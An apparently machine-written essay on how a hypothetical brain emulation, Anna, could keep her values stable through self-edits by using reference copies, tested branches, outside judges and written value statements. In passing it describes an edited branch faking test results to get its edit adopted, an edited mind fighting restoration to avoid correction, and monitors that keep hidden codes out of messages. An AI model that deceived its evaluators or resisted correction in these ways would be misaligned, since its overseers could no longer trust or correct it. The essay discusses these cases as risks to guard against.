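Anna could refuse every risky edit, which is the simplest policy, and still gain a great deal from being software. Speeding up every part of a brain in the same proportion, as Hanson suggests, leaves the circuitry doing what it did before, and so does running more copies. Engineers could check that a faster version of the program gives the same outputs as the slower one without understanding those outputs. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon gives the example of a project that is four years ahead of its rivals and whose emulations run a thousand times faster than people. It would have the equivalent of four thousand years to work on safety.

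However, Anna would have to live through those years, and she would go on learning, which changes values too. At a thousand times human speed, a decade of experience takes less than four days, and a decade is long enough for many adults' personalities to change noticeably. Nobody has observed a human mind after two hundred years of experience, let alone four thousand. If the emulation reproduced the ageing of Anna's brain, she would also have to choose between growing old and accepting an edit to prevent it.

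She could avoid most of this drift by never letting a copy live for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines groups of related emulations whose members would willingly give up their own existence for the group's aims. Each copy starts from the same saved state and works for a short time, and then a fresh copy replaces it. A group could make any number of copies this way, all with the same stable motives.

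But whatever a copy learns is lost when the copy is deleted. The group can save a new state after a copy has trained for a job, but that state will include any changes the training made to the copy's values. In a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson adds that copies who do different jobs adapt in different ways and may be hard to merge afterwards. If one Anna spends ten years learning surgery and another spends them learning law, the group may have to discard one or keep two Annas whose values have had ten years to diverge.

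An emulation that refuses edits may also be outcompeted by emulations that accept them. Shulman argues that in a competitive market people would keep copying skilled emulations until wages fell to the cost of running them. An emulation slightly less productive than its rivals might then be unable to pay for its hardware. Competition could therefore force most emulations to adopt an edit that raised productivity, even if it carried some risk of insanity or changed values.

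Even a small disadvantage would compound quickly. Suppose two families of emulations start at the same size. The family that accepts edits doubles each period, and the family that refuses them grows by a factor of 1.9. After 50 periods the refusers make up about 7 percent of the total, and after 100 periods about 0.6 percent. Shulman mentions models in which an emulation economy doubles every few weeks, so 100 periods might take only about six years.

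This selection works even if nobody edits anything. Hanson warned in *If Uploads Come First* that fast, cheap copying could by itself make evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Presumably the people most willing to copy themselves would leave the most copies. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld draws on Hanson's later work and expects selection to favour emulations that can enjoy life with little leisure and don't mind making short-lived copies of themselves. Oesterheld treats all such predictions as very weak evidence, worth a change of a few percentage points at most.

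None of this changes what Anna values. If she refuses every edit and can pay for her hardware, her loyalty to Ben faces only the ordinary risks, even if emulations like her become rare. Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell, so someone with savings might be able to keep refusing for a long time. Oesterheld also expects governments to regulate emulations more than Hanson does, although Shulman points out that countries with strict rules could fall behind and abandon those rules. Refusing edits therefore protects Anna's friendship fairly well, but it would do much less for a value that depends on influence, such as a wish to see honest people in charge.

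### Keeping an unedited copy

If Anna decides to edit herself, she can save a reference copy first. Later she can run the copy, show it how the edited Anna has been behaving, and ask whether it approves. The copy can answer by reacting, as Anna could have, and can handle almost any question she could have answered before the edit.

Participants in the 2011 discussion considered an AI that edits itself haphazardly at first and learns to protect its goals only later. One noted that it would then preserve whatever goals it had by that time, which would be too late to save the original ones. Anna can avoid this problem by saving the file before her first edit, even if she doesn't yet know how she will use it.

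Scientists protected the kilogram in much this way for over a century. From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was by definition the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris, and laboratories checked their own weights against it, usually through official copies. When scientists compared the cylinder with those copies after about a hundred years, most of the copies had gained roughly 50 micrograms relative to it. Nobody could tell whether the copies had become heavier or the cylinder lighter. Anna's file would be more dependable, because she can store it in several places and have a computer check that the copies still match bit for bit.

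It also matters which earlier version she compares herself with. Suppose each of 100 edits moves some measurable trait, such as how much of her time she would give up for a friend, by 0.5 units in the same direction, and her tests can detect only differences of at least 2 units. If she compares each version with the one immediately before it, the difference is always 0.5, so she misses it and approves all 100 edits. The trait ends up 50 units from where it started, which is 25 times the smallest difference her tests can detect. If she instead compares each version with the original, the difference reaches 2 units at the fourth edit, and her tests detect it.

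Shifts in random directions would take longer to show up but would do less harm. If each edit is equally likely to move the trait up or down by 0.5 units, the alarm goes off after 16 edits on average. Without the alarm, the typical shift after 100 edits would be about 5 units.

Comparing each version with the original limits undetected drift, but Anna could still end up 1.5 units from where she started without any warning. She also has to keep using the same original. If she saved a new reference copy after every third edit, each version would pass again, and after 99 edits the trait would have moved 49.5 units.

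Anna will be tempted to replace her old copy, because it may also object to changes she has good reason to welcome. A copy she saved before having children knows nothing about them. To judge her life fairly, it would have to learn what has happened since, and if it spent a year catching up, it would no longer be quite the Anna she saved. Short consultations reduce this problem. The edited Anna could explain one decision to the copy over an afternoon, then restart it from the saved state before asking about the next, so that no conversation influences a later one. But someone else should help decide what the copy hears, since the edited Anna might leave out whatever counts against her.

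An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it, and Anna should not leave that decision to her edited self. Salamon imagines an emulation that feels a little different after a while and reboots from disk, but an edited mind may not feel different, or may like the difference. Anna could arrange for the reference copy to run after every edit and for the computer to restore that copy unless it approves the edit. Hanson notes that emulations can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, and such an agreement could include this veto.

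The edited Anna might still regard restoration as her own death and fight it. Any mechanism strong enough to overrule her would also be dangerous if misused. Salamon adds that "Big Brother" could use reboots to keep people's goals the way it wanted them.

Restoring the copy also throws away everything Anna has learned since she saved it. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay thought that going back a day would only waste a day one doesn't remember, but going back ten years would be much closer to losing a person. Ideally, Anna would restore her old loyalty and keep her new knowledge. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that she could. He suspects that Shulman thinks of values as a small file inside a large mind, and replies that they may be hard to separate from the rest of it. If so, Anna should check herself often, so that she loses little if she has to go back.

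### Testing edited branches

Anna could avoid most restorations by first testing each edit on a branch, a separate running copy of herself. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Every test can start from the same saved state, so the branch cannot use earlier tests to work out what the examiners are looking for. Biological people cannot be tested this way because they remember earlier tests.

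An advantage of recognising values over stating them is that Anna can watch the branch live through an ordinary week, without having it work through a list of her values. She may be shocked by something she would never have thought to write down, such as the way it speaks to waiters.

Suppose the branch makes 3,000 independent choices and the unedited Anna finds every one acceptable. If the branch fails in a proportion p of such situations, the probability that it gets through all 3,000 without a failure is

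(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. Anna can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, the limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n, unless n is very small:

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 similar choices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
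| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

Whether a 0.1 percent failure rate is good enough depends on how serious the failures are. Ten forgotten birthdays in 10,000 choices would hardly matter to a friendship, but ten betrayals would end most friendships.

The tests also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. If Anna stages 3,000 versions of the same phone call from a hospital, changing only the ward and the time of day, she may learn no more than she would from 30 distinct situations. The limit would then be closer to 10 percent.

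Anna could also mislead herself by trying many edits and keeping the ones that pass. A branch with a failure rate of 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so if she tries 100 such branches, about five will pass by luck. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that update themselves, says that anyone testing for drift needs a fixed set of safety tests and records of what the system rejected as well as what it selected. Such records would at least show Anna how many branches failed for each one that passed. She could then test any branch that passed on another 3,000 new situations. A branch with a failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass both rounds only about once in 400 attempts.

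Anna cannot learn how the branch will behave in new kinds of situations by repeating the same kinds of tests. Suppose 99 percent of her future choices resemble those in her tests, and the branch fails in 0.1 percent of them. In the remaining 1 percent, it fails half the time. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.6 percent, six times the limit she calculated, and about five in six of its failures occur in kinds of situations she never tested. An edit that makes her more intelligent will tend to increase the share of untested situations, because she will have options that nobody could have offered her in the tests.

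Other failures may appear only after the tests have ended. Yudkowsky warned that some kinds of madness might incubate in a test branch before becoming visible. Extra branches help if the delay varies by chance. Suppose an edit creates a constant risk of a breakdown, with an average wait of 20 years. A single branch has only about a 22 percent chance of breaking down within five years, but about 22 out of 100 branches would do so, and Anna could hardly miss that. If the edit instead used up some reserve that always ran out in the sixth year, all 100 branches would finish a five-year test in good health. Anna would need a longer test to find the problem. At a thousand times human speed, she could run a branch through an 80-year life in about a month, provided she could also give it a realistic world to live in.

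Ordinary tests could easily miss an edit that makes a branch harder to correct or changes which further edits it will accept. As *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* points out, such an edit may not hurt the branch's immediate performance. Anna should therefore check how a branch responds to criticism, for example whether it behaves differently after Ben tells it that it has hurt him. She should also offer it edits that she would refuse, and see whether it refuses them too.

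A branch may also have a reason to pretend. If the edit has changed what it wants, it will probably want Anna to adopt the edit, and it remembers everything she knew about the tests when it was copied. Restarting the branch removes its memories of earlier tests, but it still remembers planning them. Anna would do better to let someone else choose the situations without telling her what they are.

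### Relying on other judges

People close to Anna would be the natural choice. After a brain disease, relatives may notice that the patient has become colder even when the patient denies it, though they can also misremember what the patient used to be like. Ben could say whether a branch still seems like his friend without needing a theory of friendship.

A result from *Devil's Moltbook*, discussed in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, also gives some theoretical support for outside oversight. Under certain formal assumptions, a system cannot keep evolving, remain completely isolated and preserve its safety all at once. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats this as a constraint for designers to work with, not as a law about every real system, and recommends asking which outside oversight covers each kind of update. If the assumptions apply to an emulation, it would risk losing its safety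 by editing itself in private for centuries.

Biological friends would find it hard to keep up with a fast emulation. If Anna runs a thousand times faster than Ben, an hour's conversation with him takes nearly six weeks of her time, so she would have to slow down or consult other emulations. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The paper is about dangers to society, but slower hardware would also give an emulation's friends more time to notice it changing.

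Shulman describes how emulations might monitor one another. Two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different person, could enforce a treaty through teams with members from both sides. Every member of a team would see the same information and could raise the alarm alone. The teams' messages to the outside would be short and public, to prevent anyone from hiding a code in them. The teams would also regularly return to a saved state so that neither side could exploit what the teams had learned. Anna could set up a smaller version with copies of herself, her sister and Ben, all saved before the edit.

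A mixed panel should catch more harmful changes than a panel of Anna's copies. If three judges each miss 20 percent of harmful changes, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same change less than 1 percent of the time. Three copies of Anna would mostly miss the same changes, so they would be little better than one copy. But the judges on a mixed panel would also want different things. Anna's sister may never have liked Ben, and Ben might happily approve an edit that made Anna more devoted to him than she wants to be.

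Instruments have no such interests, although somebody still has to interpret their readings. Engineers could give the original and the branch the same news and compare activity in regions that carry value signals. From a large difference, Anna would learn where to look more closely, but she could not conclude that her values had changed, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Similar activity would not prove that her values had stayed the same either, since the test might not have involved whatever the edit altered.

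Judging becomes much harder if the edit succeeds. Salamon warns that brains could quickly become inhuman once people start editing them, and a much cleverer Anna may do things that no judge can evaluate. Suppose she stops visiting Ben because she has worked out, for reasons nobody else can follow, that her visits slow his recovery. Her judges might mistake this for disloyalty and restore the old Anna. But if she had lost interest in Ben, she could give them the same explanation. They could wait to see whether he recovers, but many important decisions have no simple check, or none that comes in time.

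Anna might deal with this by improving herself in small steps and asking each version to explain the next one to the versions before it. That would work only if every explanation were reliable. If each of ten versions judged correctly 95 percent of the time, and a single error spoiled the verdict, the original Anna would get a sound verdict only about 60 percent of the time. She could also give the judges more time, so that an unedited copy could spend a year on a question that the edited Anna settled in an hour. This should help with long calculations, but less with ideas that the unedited Anna could not understand however long she had. If no judge can assess the result of an edit, the cautious choice is to refuse it and accept the disadvantages of falling behind.

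Someone who broke into Anna's computer could defeat all these precautions by altering the reference copy or the judges along with Anna herself. Eckersley and Sandberg think the dangers of brain emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if that time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software, but add that openness may be more dangerous if computers are bound to remain insecure. Anna could protect herself a little by leaving copies of the file with several people who distrust one another, since an attacker would then have to alter them all.

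### What happens to the copies

If Anna tests 100 edits in 3,000 situations each and starts a fresh branch for every situation, she needs 300,000 branches. If every test lasts an hour, the branches will live through about 34 years in total. If every test lasts five years, to catch slow failures, the total is 1.5 million years. Shulman expects most experiments with altered brains to leave the emulations impaired or mentally ill, so much of that time could be miserable. *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes an article by Anders Sandberg on the ethical problems of emulating brains for research, and Anna's programme would raise those problems in an extreme form.

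People disagree about whether ending a branch would kill anyone. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Shulman notes that the question concerned a person's successor, not a copy that disappears while another copy, which never shared its latest experiences, carries on.

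Some people would see ending an hour-old branch as no worse than forgetting an evening. That view is harder to defend for a branch that has lived for five years and made its own friends. It is hardest to defend for a branch that fails the tests, because if the edit has given it new values, no surviving Anna will carry on what it cared about.

Anna's consent does not fully solve the problem. She can agree in advance to end any branch that fails, but the branches that fail are the ones least like the person who agreed. She could pause and store them, though a branch that nobody restarts may gain little from being stored. She could also pay to keep them running, which would be decent to do for one or two former selves, but few emulations could afford it for thousands if wages barely covered the cost of running one.

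The values Anna is trying to protect may therefore limit how much testing she can do. If she believes that every branch is a person, she cannot create and end 300,000 of them without violating one of her own values. She will have to test less, and either make fewer edits or take a bigger risk with each. An emulation that regards its branches as disposable can test as much as its budget allows. Oesterheld expects competition to favour such emulations, and suggests that they might come to care morally about the whole family of copies rather than each copy, much as some people care more about saving a species than about saving each animal. If so, the emulations with the best-protected values would tend to be those that never much valued the life of a single copy.

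## Writing the values down before editing

Anna could copy a document 300,000 times and delete every copy without harming anyone, so a written statement of her values would be a much less harmful safeguard than test branches. Omohundro also recommends this remedy. An early AI system may have its goals buried in an algorithm. If it can reason about the future, it will realise that its later versions will also want to modify themselves, and that those changes will reliably serve its present goals only if it makes those goals clear. For Anna, this means specifying her values in words before anyone edits her working memory.

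### What a written statement would add

*Rational agents have universal drives* calls the utility function the "most precious part" of a system, and predicts that systems will store their data in several places with error detection. Anna can already do that with her reference copy. But if she wrote her values down, her sister could read the document in an evening, and a panel of judges could compare a branch's behaviour with it without starting another Anna. An engineer who wanted to prove that an edit preserves her loyalty would then have a definition to work from.

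A list of values would not be enough. Omohundro notes that if the owner of a chess-playing robot also wants it to play draughts, the robot needs some way to weigh one game against the other. Anna would likewise have to write down how much honesty she would give up for a given gain in kindness.

Writing values down could also make them easier to change. *Rational agents have universal drives* describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to alter its goals and promote a marketer's products. Suppose Anna cannot pay for her hardware, and a company offers to cover the bill if she recommends its insurance to her friends. If a document controls her behaviour, the company can demand an extra clause and check that she has added it. If her values exist only in her circuitry, neither she nor the company knows where to make the change.

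### Whether people have goals to write down

One participant in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* accuses Omohundro of assuming an agent with certain properties and then showing that it has them. Most people are not like that agent. Someone who wants dinner and finds the cupboard empty does not kill and eat a neighbour. Another participant answers that this person is still maximising something, because pursuing a goal within limits is much like pursuing a different goal that includes penalties for crossing them. The critic replies that on so loose a definition even a leaf in the wind has a goal, which is to follow the path that physics dictates. Because such a definition fits every possible behaviour, it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

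If any behaviour maximises some function, as the critic says, then so does the edited Anna's. A function fitted to her choices after she abandoned Ben would describe those choices as accurately as one fitted beforehand would describe her earlier ones.

Someone else suggested that Omohundro's argument would apply to a very humanlike mind if it could try out new brain components, as an emulation could. The critic disagreed, because the difficulty of changing brains is only one of many things that stop people from behaving like ideal agents.

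Omohundro nevertheless expects self-improving systems to end up representing their goals as utility functions, because of a theorem from economics. Roughly, others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it gave each outcome a number and sought the highest average. In his example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No set of numbers fits these preferences, since Memphis would need a higher number than itself. If the person pays a dollar for each move to a preferred city, after three moves they have spent three dollars and are back where they started.

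This gives Anna a reason to remove circles from her preferences, but it does not show that she already has a utility function to discover. She could avoid paying to end up back where she started by refusing the third move. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* argues more generally that a system's intelligence alone does not imply that it pursues goals. An answer in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* rejects the idea that humans have a set of separate "true" values to discover.

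### Gathering judgements and settling conflicts

Anna would have to start from her judgements. She could record what she would do in hundreds of real and imagined situations. But people who report their values accurately when given a list may still leave some out when they write their own.

Anna would also have to describe what she wants to happen, not the signs she recognises it by. Omohundro imagines a chess robot that counts its wins in a register. If its goal is to maximise that number, it can raise the number without playing. Similarly, if Anna writes that she wants to feel close to Ben, an edit that produced the feeling while she ignored his calls would satisfy the document.

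Some of her judgements will conflict. On a free evening she might prefer seeing Ben to finishing her work, finishing her work to resting, and resting to seeing Ben. She has to reverse at least one of these preferences before she can write them down consistently, and she can't tell which from the preferences alone.

She may also want different things at different times. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes Alice, who keeps turning a switch on while she is human and off while she is a werewolf. Both sides of her waste resources on the struggle and would do better to settle it. If Anna wants company in the morning and solitude at night, she could decide to see Ben on Saturdays. But that would be a new policy, so she would have changed her values slightly to record them.

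### A rule for comforting lies

Suppose Anna values both honesty and kindness and wants a rule for when to tell a comforting lie. She remembers four occasions and rates, from 0 to 10, how much the truth would hurt the other person and how useful it would be to them:

| Question | Hurt | Usefulness | Could the person act on the truth? | Anna's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asked if she liked the scarf he had knitted her | 3 | 1 | No | Lied |
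| A colleague asked if the talk he was about to give had any mistakes | 2 | 7 | Yes | Told the truth |
| Her sister asked if her fiancé was seeing someone else | 8 | 9 | Yes | Told the truth |
| Her dying grandmother asked if her garden had survived a storm | 6 | 1 | No | Lied |

Anna might write either of two rules that fit all four choices: "Lie if the truth would hurt more than it would help" or "Tell the truth if the person can act on it, and otherwise spare them."

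Then Ben, in hospital, asks whether his doctors expect him to live, and they don't. Anna rates the hurt of the truth at 9 and its usefulness at 6, because he would still have time to make peace with his brother. She should lie if she decides by weighing hurt against help, but tell him the truth if she decides by whether he can act on it. Her past choices don't favour either answer.

She could imagine the conversation, find that she would tell him, and cross out the rule about hurt. But suppose Ben once made her promise never to give him news like this. Neither rule mentions promises, so she needs another clause. She may also feel sure of her answer one day and doubt it the next. In that case she is probably making up her mind rather than reporting a value she already had.

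The number of rules that fit Anna's past decisions grows very quickly with the number of features that matter. If only five yes-or-no features of a situation matter, there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of situation. Once Anna has settled 20 of them, 12 remain open, and 2¹² = 4,096 complete rules agree with everything she has decided. With ten features there are 1,024 kinds of situation, and the number of rules that agree with the same 20 decisions has 303 digits. Preferring simple rules would eliminate most of them, but it would not settle which of Anna's two rules to choose, because both were simple.

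The document might also omit whole values. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, criticises plans to give an AI ten commandments. He imagines human motivation as a sum of 245 parts, U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, of which the commandments capture rough versions of ten. The number is illustrative, and he notes that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. Suppose a plan improves the ten listed values by 5 each and worsens the other 235 by 1 each. The document would score this as a gain of 50, when the total across all 245 values falls by 185. The limit on the loss from a slightly wrong utility function is not reassuring when the gaps are this large.

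Yudkowsky also points out that such commandments make sense only to readers who already have human emotions. The unedited Anna would notice if her document recommended something monstrous and would assume she had worded it badly, but after an edit to her emotions, she might follow it exactly as written.

### Whether a description could be shorter than the mind

The 2025 essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives a reason to think that such gaps are unavoidable. It describes each person as "the source and definition" of their own values, and says it is plausible that only an emulation of a person could be a successor that perfectly shares their values. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that someone's values may be about as complex as their whole mind, in which case evaluating them exactly would mean running the mind. Some people may have simpler values, such as a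 strict utilitarian who wants only to satisfy as many preferences as possible. But even that person probably cares a little more about themselves and their friends than about others, which makes a description of their values much longer.

At a rough estimate of one byte per connection, the 100 trillion connections in a human brain would fill 100 terabytes, about as much as the text of 100 million long books. If every connection matters to Anna's values, she could not write them all down. If only one in a million does, she would need about 100 books, which is daunting but possible.

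Nobody knows the real proportion. Morris and colleagues needed at most nine weights to model how someone chose between homes, so some preferences are easy to summarise, at least approximately. The essay's claim is about exact evaluation, but a document could be far from exact and still show that something had gone badly wrong.

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI, challenged the philosophical assumption behind the claim. Much of human motivation consists of emotions, drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences, which are not yet consistent preferences. There may be facts about the right way to turn these into consistent preferences. If so, someone who knew those facts could in principle write Anna's values down. If there are no such facts, Anna can only think until she makes up her mind, and others would have to run her to learn the result.

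The essay's author thinks the second view is basically right. Dai objected that philosophers disagree widely about such questions and are unlikely to settle them soon, so a safety plan should not depend on one answer. Dai added that if the facts exist, an emulation might be bad at protecting its own values, because it might never discover the facts or might not care to. The author replied that the plan requires only some emulations to work out their values, and that they would have plenty of time.

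Dai's challenge weakens the claim that no document could be right, but it does not help Anna write one now. She would need to know the correct method, and nobody can teach it to her. If there is a correct method, she could also be wrong about how to rank Ben, work and rest, even if she were perfectly happy with her ranking.

### Pointing to values through reflection

Instead of describing her values, Anna could write "whatever I would endorse on reflection". Yudkowsky's proposal takes this approach. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

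Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky intended it as the starting instruction for a powerful AI acting on behalf of all humanity, so it also involves finding wishes that people would agree on. Anna needs only the part about a single person. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* presents the idea as an argument that programming an AI with what people think they want would not be enough.

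A pointer like this covers situations Anna has never considered, and it allows for mistakes. If her rule about comforting lies is bad, she would presumably discover that by reflecting. In this kind of reflection, a person compares their general principles with their judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit. The philosopher John Rawls called the result "reflective equilibrium".

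The view Anna settles on may depend on which case she considers first. If she thinks first about her grandmother's garden, she may decide that honesty matters only when it does people some good. If she thinks first about her sister's fiancé, she may decide that comforting lies are disrespectful, and regret the one she told her grandmother. Either view could be stable once she reached it. Yudkowsky accepts that different initial definitions of volition may lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expresses doubt that even one person's values always settle into a single equilibrium.

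Yudkowsky responds to this uncertainty by trusting distant reflection more as a reason to avoid an action than as a reason to take one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake that exists. If the results are too unpredictable, his AI should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing. Anna could similarly refuse any edit that she would probably regret on reflection or would endorse only for reasons she cannot yet follow.

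A short description of someone's values can still take a lot of work to apply. In one online exchange about fixed goals, a sceptic remarked that even a rock has a goal if "behave exactly like this particular rock" counts as one. That goal is short to state, but following it requires knowing how the rock behaves. Similarly, to learn what Anna would endorse on reflection, someone has to work out how her reflection would go. If her values are as complex as her mind, they would have to run a copy of her for as long as the reflection takes, which brings back much of the ethical concern that the document was supposed to avoid.

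### Who does the reflecting after an edit

After an edit, the "I" in "whatever I would endorse on reflection" may refer to the edited Anna. Let R(m) be what a mind m would endorse after reflecting as well as it can, and let m₀ and m₁ be Anna before and after the edit. If "I" always refers to the current mind, the edit changes what the phrase refers to from R(m₀) to R(m₁).

Suppose the edit makes Anna impatient with sentiment. However long she reflects, she now concludes that a friendship is worth keeping only while it benefits her. When she drops Ben, she can compare her decision with R(m₁) and find that they agree, but she can't tell from this that R(m₀) was different.

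Yudkowsky wants the method of reflection to be one that people would endorse on reflection, but this does not solve the problem, since an edited mind may approve of its own way of thinking. He discusses a similar difficulty with brain damage and Alzheimer's disease. If an AI extrapolated only the patient's wishes, the result might not include what most people would call rescue. He leaves the answer to humanity's combined volition, but suggests that this volition might require every mind to grow into some acceptable state before deciding where to go next.

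Anna can choose an acceptable state in advance by writing "whatever the mind in this file would endorse on reflection" and naming her reference copy as the file. No later edit changes R(m₀), so the pointer lasts as long as the file does. But it keeps the old copy's blind spots, such as not knowing about any children Anna has had since.

The edited Anna may still read the instruction differently. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that nothing in a mind, including its conceptual schemes, survives a great deal of deep change unless it has to. She might keep the instruction word for word but come to think that ten seconds of simulation count as reflection. Before editing, Anna should therefore also write down how long the copy will reflect, what information it will receive and who will run it.

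### When the document replaces the person

A document protects Anna only if she follows it. She could consult it, but then her edited brain would interpret it and decide whether to obey. She could instead build it into herself as a fixed goal that overrides her other motives. That would stop her from ignoring it, but it might be a more drastic edit than any edit it was meant to make safe.

The remark about the rock came from an exchange that began with someone who feared losing themselves to value drift over a very long life and wanted "goal slots" to separate their values from their abilities. The sceptic replied that replacing all their motives with a fixed goal would feel like dying and leaving their possessions to someone they had no reason to trust. The goal would change the sceptic's behaviour only when they would otherwise have decided that pursuing it was a bad idea on balance. The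 sceptic would accept narrower precautions, such as one against becoming a heroin addict. A defender of the slots answered that the aim was control. Without some way to pause drift, a person might lose themselves bit by bit over a million years before deciding how they wanted to change. With the slots, the person could alter their own goals when they were ready.

The feeling of dying may reflect something a document can easily leave out. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the author wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be satisfied if someone else solved them. Anna may likewise want to be the one who sits with Ben. If her document specifies only that Ben be comfortable and have company, a successor that didn't miss him at all could satisfy it by hiring an excellent nurse.

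The sceptic is right that a fixed goal matters only when it conflicts with the person's own judgement, but the edit may have damaged that judgement. Suppose Anna faces 1,000 decisions with two options each. Her document recommends the wrong option in 50 of them, and the unedited Anna would choose wrongly in 10 others. They disagree 60 times and she is right in 50 of those, so following the document over her judgement would do more harm than good. Now suppose a bad edit makes her choose wrongly in 200 decisions, none of them among those 50. They disagree 250 times, and the document is right in 200.

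Anna cannot tell from a single disagreement whether she or the document is wrong. But she could notice that disagreements had risen from 60 to 250, and have her reference copy investigate why. The document would not need to be complete or have any power over her for this to work. However, this check would miss an edit that affected only values she had never written down, because the number of disagreements would stay at 60.
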